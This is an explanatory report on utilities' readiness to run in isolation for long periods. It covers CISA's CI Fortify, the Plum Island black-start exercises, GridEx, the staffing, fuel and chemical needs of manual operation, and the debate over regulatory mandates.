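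This arrangement doesn't suit AI that has to adjust equipment continuously, such as the blowers at a sewage works. In those cases, the utility has to rely on fixed limits in the controller, with the ordinary control program as a fallback.

A local AI system could even help malware carried in on a memory stick. Stuxnet's developers had to supply detailed knowledge of the plant in advance, whereas future malware might get some of it by questioning an assistant with access to the engineering manuals. This risk is hypothetical, but the precautions are simple. The utility can limit which people and computers may use the assistant, log every request, and leave out documents the assistant doesn't need.

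The utility must also be able to rebuild the AI. Its offline backups should include the model, its settings and the test cases, and any licence has to work without an outside server. If the AI's server fails in the seventh week and no supplier can deliver a replacement, operators will have to run the plant without the AI.

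## Whether utilities can run disconnected

The closest thing to a real test of long isolation is Ukraine's recovery from the December 2015 attack, when power companies ran some equipment by hand for more than two months. Other evidence comes from short emergencies, such as those in Minnesota, and from exercises lasting a week or less. Governments are now asking utilities to plan for much longer isolation.

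### What CI Fortify assumes and what it has found

CISA launched an American version of Australia's CI Fortify on 5 May 2026. CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation* reports that CISA wants operators to be able to deliver essential services after disconnecting from their office networks, their vendors and other companies' telecommunications equipment. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, describes the programme as a plan for when cyber security fails, according to DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026).

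TechInformed reports that operators should assume that phone, internet and vendor services may be unreliable and that intruders may have some access to their operational technology. JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense goes further in POWER, writing that CISA assumes intruders will already be inside. Both are planning assumptions and don't mean that CISA has found intruders in every utility.

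Isolation doesn't remove intruders who are already inside, so CISA also recommends planning for recovery. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the agency's advice to practise replacing systems or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails and equipment stops working.

CISA began assessing operators in a pilot and declined to name them. At an event on 21 September 2026, officials said the assessments were still under way and that CISA would turn the results into practical guidance, according to MeriTalk. The public therefore can't yet tell how many of these operators could isolate themselves, or for how long. Rogers warned at the same event that short tests of single parts can mislead, saying "until you test it for real on your whole system, you just don't know".

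Castellanos writes that most utilities assume they are more isolated than they are, and that audits often find undisclosed connections. He gives no numbers, and his company sells security services. But his claim is consistent with CISA's summer 2026 warning to water utilities about modems installed by vendors.

### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

The most realistic trials took place on Plum Island, a government research site off Long Island, New York. They tested a black start, which means restarting a dead grid without outside power. A large power station needs electricity for its own equipment before it can generate any. Operators therefore start a small diesel generator, use it to energise a line to the next substation, and work outwards until they can start the large stations. Engineers call the route from the diesel generator to the large stations a cranking path.

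DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran seven exercises in the series between 2017 and 2020. The fourth, in November 2018, is the best documented. More than 100 people took part over seven days, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018). They worked on a separate grid with live 13.2-kilovolt lines, substations housed in trailers and 40 or 50 circuit breakers, some of which the attacking team had compromised. In the scenario, a cyber attack had blacked out the region for a month and drained the backup batteries. Real grid operators ran two fictional utilities and were ordered to keep power on in one building, where inflatable figures collapsed whenever it failed.

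*Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes how one utility, which at first trusted none of its computers, got power to the building by sending workers out to flip switches by hand. Joining the two utilities' grids and keeping them stable was harder. CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports that by the sixth day the operators had connected the grids but were struggling to keep them stable. The organisers then launched an attack that wiped data, and the teams had to rebuild many of their network settings. One utility lost power again, but the operators had restored the building's supply by the end of the seventh day.

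That success is weak evidence of how a real recovery would go. The organisers made the attacks harder whenever the operators did well, so Defense One judged that a narrow success was almost certain from the start. The problems during the exercise are more informative. Researchers spent a whole day investigating a suspected attack that turned out to be an ordinary quirk of the grid. Rain grounded a balloon meant to detect which lines were live. Some tools needed their inventors to come and adjust them, which meant waiting an hour or two for a ferry. In a national blackout, with few such experts and many utilities calling them, the wait could be days.

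The last exercise, in October 2020, addressed the shortage of experts by having volunteers from utilities and the National Guard operate the tools, and it required three utilities to work out how to feed power to each other, according to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021). Twelve private organisations sent teams over two years. The Energy Department has continued the work as Liberty Eclipse, with full-scale exercises since 2022, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid*.

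A regional grid is much larger than a handful of substations. DARPA says that if operators lose their control software in a blackout, engineers may spend weeks building models of tens of thousands of grid nodes by hand before they can restore power reliably. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a prototype that builds such models in minutes or less on an ordinary laptop. A utility would need a working copy and recent grid data before it disconnected. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* notes that no group of utilities has ever had to attempt this kind of restart after a real cyber attack.

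American military bases have disconnected from the public grid on purpose. EIS Council's *Why the World’s Leading Organizations Run Black Start Exercises* cites five such exercises, in which bases started their own generators, checked that vital functions kept running and then reconnected. A base is a single site with its own supply, so these exercises are more relevant to a water works than to a transmission company.

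### GridEx and the loss of communications

GridEx is much larger than the Plum Island trials, but it tests plans and decisions rather than equipment. NERC's information-sharing centre runs it every two years. According to the American Public Power Association (2025), more than 370 organisations took part on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2023, and a tabletop discussion followed on 20 November. SecurityWeek's *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise* (2025) reports that participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70 per cent and that some water and telecommunications companies also took part.

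The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state, including drone attacks on a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear power station. Facilities Dive reports that utilities were unsure afterwards which drone defences they may legally use, since American law largely prevents them from stopping a drone in flight. In its March 2026 report, NERC also asked grid coordinators and industry leaders to make sure they could still communicate with each other in a large emergency, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*.

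Participants in the 2021 GridEx exercise agreed that losing communications "would essentially halt the grid restoration process", Utility Dive reported. CI Fortify tells grid companies to assume that public phone and internet services may fail. If those services do fail, a company can restore power only if it has its own radio or fibre network, with enough backup power to outlast the blackout.

| Exercise | What was real | Length | What it left untested |
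|---|---|---|---|
| Plum Island, November 2018 | Power lines, breakers and substations for two small utilities | 7 days | A full-sized grid, and weeks of running after the restart |
| Plum Island, October 2020 | The same kind of equipment, for three small utilities | 5 days | The same |
| GridEx VIII, November 2025 | Staff, emergency plans and messages | 2 days, then a tabletop | Whether equipment would work with its links cut |

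### What manual operation needs

CISA has long told operators to keep the ability to run their equipment by hand. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) adds that they should routinely test backups, standby systems and their ability to run in isolation. Running by hand for a weekend takes mainly overtime, but a utility that had to do it for three months could run short of people before anything else.

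In July 2026, Plymouth, Minnesota, had to run 16 unstaffed pump stations and towers by hand. Suppose a town with the same number sends somebody to each one three times a day, and each visit takes half an hour including the drive. The visits would take 24 hours of work a day, or 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. At $50 an hour, 90 days of visits would cost $108,000. Keeping one extra person at the treatment works day and night would cost the same again. A town with three operators could not staff even one of these jobs. The wage and visiting times are invented, but a utility can easily repeat the calculation with its own figures.

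Utilities often lend each other crews after hurricanes, and CyberScoop notes that they increasingly plan to do the same after cyber attacks. This would work much less well if an attack hit the whole region, the situation CI Fortify is meant for, because neighbouring utilities would have fewer crews to spare.

The extra people also need the right skills. Someone who has only changed a tank's level from a screen may not know which valve to open first at the local panel, or how long the pump can run against a closed valve. Manual operation can also remove automatic checks, as in the fluoride release in Sandy, Utah. Staff who dose chemicals by hand therefore have to test the water more often, and they need training to do it.

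A utility that plans only for wear can spend little on spare parts. If each of its 50 controllers has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, it should expect 0.25 failures in three months, so one spare will usually be enough. But if an intruder ruins all 50, it will need 50 replacements. Few utilities would buy a full second set, so they have to decide which pumps they could run without a controller and stock spare controllers for the others.

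A water utility that disconnects its networks still has grid power, so it needs generator fuel only if the grid fails too. A diesel generator producing 200 kilowatts burns about 54 litres an hour, or 1,300 litres a day, so a 5,000-litre tank would last less than four days. Running the generator for 90 days would take about 117,000 litres. The utility would therefore depend on fuel deliveries during a crisis in which hospitals and phone companies want the same fuel.

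Chemicals raise a similar problem. Treating 8 million litres of water a day with 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre takes 16 kilograms of chlorine, or about 128 litres of a typical 12.5 per cent solution. Three months' supply would be about 11,500 litres, but the utility can't rely on a stockpile because the solution weakens in storage, and faster in warm weather. It needs regular deliveries and a way to order and pay for them while its office systems are down.

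Figures for the full cost of readiness are harder to find. Sobczak reports that DARPA's programme began with $77 million in federal funding, but this paid for research tools and exercises. The accounts of the Plum Island trials don't include an estimate of what a utility would have to spend to reach the same readiness. CI Fortify's assessments could provide some of this information if CISA publishes staff hours and costs along with its technical lessons.

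### Four kinds of utility

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that the assessments would differ between sectors. Water systems aren't necessarily designed to prioritise particular customers, whereas an electricity company can more easily choose which areas to supply. Everyone along a water main keeps or loses pressure together, so a water utility that wants to protect a hospital may have to supply the whole district.

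The durations in this table are estimates from how such systems work. No utility has publicly tested them.

| Operator | Links it could cut | How long | What it would have to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small water utility | Internet, vendor logins and mobile modems | Permanently, if staff can visit every site | A phone, and enough people for the rounds |
| Large water utility | Office, vendor and cloud links | Weeks to months, with preparation | Its own network between pumps, tanks and treatment works |
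| Transmission operator | Remote logins, then office and vendor links | Weeks to months for these; perhaps hours or days for all links to neighbours | Its links to substations, and a way to talk to neighbouring grids |
| Owner of scattered solar plants | The manufacturer's remote access | Permanently, if a local company does the maintenance | A way for the grid operator to see output and order reductions |

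The small water utility has the simplest system and the fewest people. It may be able to do without remote control permanently, as one wastewater operator in Minnesota always had. But if its only two operators fall ill in the same week, someone still has to watch the tanks. One compromise is to keep a device that reports tank levels but can't send commands.

A large water utility has engineers, stores and probably its own radio or fibre network, so it is the best placed of the four to run disconnected for a long time. It also has more hidden dependencies to find. If it lost its private network as well, crews would have to look after perhaps hundreds of sites, and stored water would give them between a few hours and a day or two to organise.

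A transmission operator can't replace its network with people for long. Staffing 100 substations around the clock would take at least 420 people, and they would still need to coordinate every switching operation with the control room. The longer the operator goes without automatic readings from its neighbours, the more likely it is to miss a problem that starts in their systems, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

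The solar owner's plants will keep generating without outside instructions, as the Polish wind and solar farms did in 2025, so losing the network does the owner little harm at first. The grid operator bears more of the risk. If voltage rises on a sunny day and nobody can reduce the plants' output remotely, the owner has to send crews. With 200 plants and ten crews that each reach two a day, changing one setting everywhere would take ten days. The owner should therefore agree safe settings with the grid operator before disconnecting, and the grid operator needs another way to cut the plants off.

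### The rules so far

The United States briefly required inspections of water utilities' control systems. In March 2023 the EPA told states that existing rules obliged them to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during sanitary surveys, the regular inspections of drinking-water systems. Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa challenged this in court the next month, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams, and two water associations joined them. The court suspended the requirement in July. The EPA formally withdrew it that October but encouraged states to carry out the checks voluntarily (Fox, 2023, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*).

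The requirement was an inspection and would not have made any utility disconnect. NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023) explains that opponents still called it ineffective and burdensome. MeriTalk reported that they also said it would cost suppliers too much and customers would pay. The AWWA (2023), the main American association of water professionals, argued that sanitary surveys were the wrong tool. It wanted a system like the electricity industry's, in which sector experts help set the requirements and a federal agency oversees them.

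North American power companies already work under such a system. NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards are mandatory, and one of them requires companies to test their plans for responding to a cyber incident at least every 15 months. A separate standard sets a 36-month interval. Graham (2025) writes in *GridEx VIII* that companies can meet these requirements with a scaled-down GridEx kit or a tabletop discussion based on slides. Small companies can therefore afford to test, but a company can also pass without disconnecting anything.

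Mandatory standards can also lag behind changes in who controls the equipment. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that federal auditors in 2026 found new generators running before their owners had registered them, and affiliates and vendors with combined control over groups of generators. The auditors also raised the issue of AI tools' access. An isolation rule that covered only the utility's own control room would miss much of this.

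Lithuania has gone furthest towards requiring disconnection. In November 2024 its parliament voted 79 to 1, with 6 abstentions, to stop Chinese companies from remotely controlling solar farms, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts. LRT (2024) reported that the country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size. The law applied to new sites from May 2025 and gave existing ones until May 2026 to comply, according to pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024).

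Owners can still buy Chinese equipment. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* explains that the law only stops the manufacturer from updating, maintaining or reconfiguring it remotely without a third party. The plant can therefore stay online, and an intruder who broke into the third party might gain the same control. Because of its size limit, the law also doesn't cover 10-kilowatt rooftop systems, although 10,000 of them add up to 100 megawatts, as much as a thousand 100-kilowatt farms.

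### Who pays

Most utilities recover their costs from customers, so customers usually pay for isolation through their water and power bills. A large company can spread the cost of a new network over a million accounts. A town the size of Braham, with 1,700 people, would have to divide the $108,000 cost of manual rounds among perhaps 700 households, or about $154 each.

Public help for small utilities has mostly been advice and services. CISA scans water utilities' internet addresses for exposed equipment for free, and the GridEx kit gives small power companies a ready-made exercise. The 2021 infrastructure law also provided $250 million over five years, ending in 2026, for cyber security at rural and municipal electric utilities. That money doesn't cover water utilities, but they can apply for loans from federally supported state funds.

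CI Fortify first helps operators that matter for defence, public health and the national economy, which is reasonable for a programme short of staff. As a result, a small town with no military base nearby will probably wait a long time for an assessment, even though the intruders of July 2026 reached small towns first.

### Whether to require isolation

The economic case for a mandate is that a utility's customers pay the whole cost of preparing but get only part of the benefit. Voluntary programmes also tend to reach the utilities that are already attentive. The water sector had more than three years of voluntary advice after the court suspended the EPA's requirement, and intruders still found over 100 exposed systems in one month.

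The EPA's inspections might have prevented some of that. Drinking-water utilities have a sanitary survey every three years, so by July 2026 an inspector would have asked nearly all of them about their controllers. Some would presumably have removed an exposed modem or set a password. Others would have given a wrong answer because they didn't know the modem was there, and an inspector trained to check wells and tanks might not have noticed it. The AWWA's objection has some force here, but it is an argument for sending better-trained inspectors.

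The case against requiring three months of isolation is much stronger. Nobody has shown what it would cost, CISA hasn't published what its assessments found, and some grid companies can't fully isolate themselves because they rent their communication lines. A small utility facing a fine might write a plan that satisfies the regulator and never test it. A real test could also interrupt the supply the rule is supposed to protect if someone pulls the wrong cable.

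A narrower mandate would avoid most of these problems. Regulators could require utilities to take controllers off the open internet and to cancel the logins of people who leave. The AWWA said former employees and contractors had tampered with controls at water utilities in California and Kansas using logins that had not been canceled. Regulators could also require larger utilities to disconnect for a few hours each year, with staff standing by at the sites, and report what stopped working. Utilities could extend the test to a day and then a week as they fixed each fault. This would give regulators real costs and failure rates before they decided whether to demand three months.
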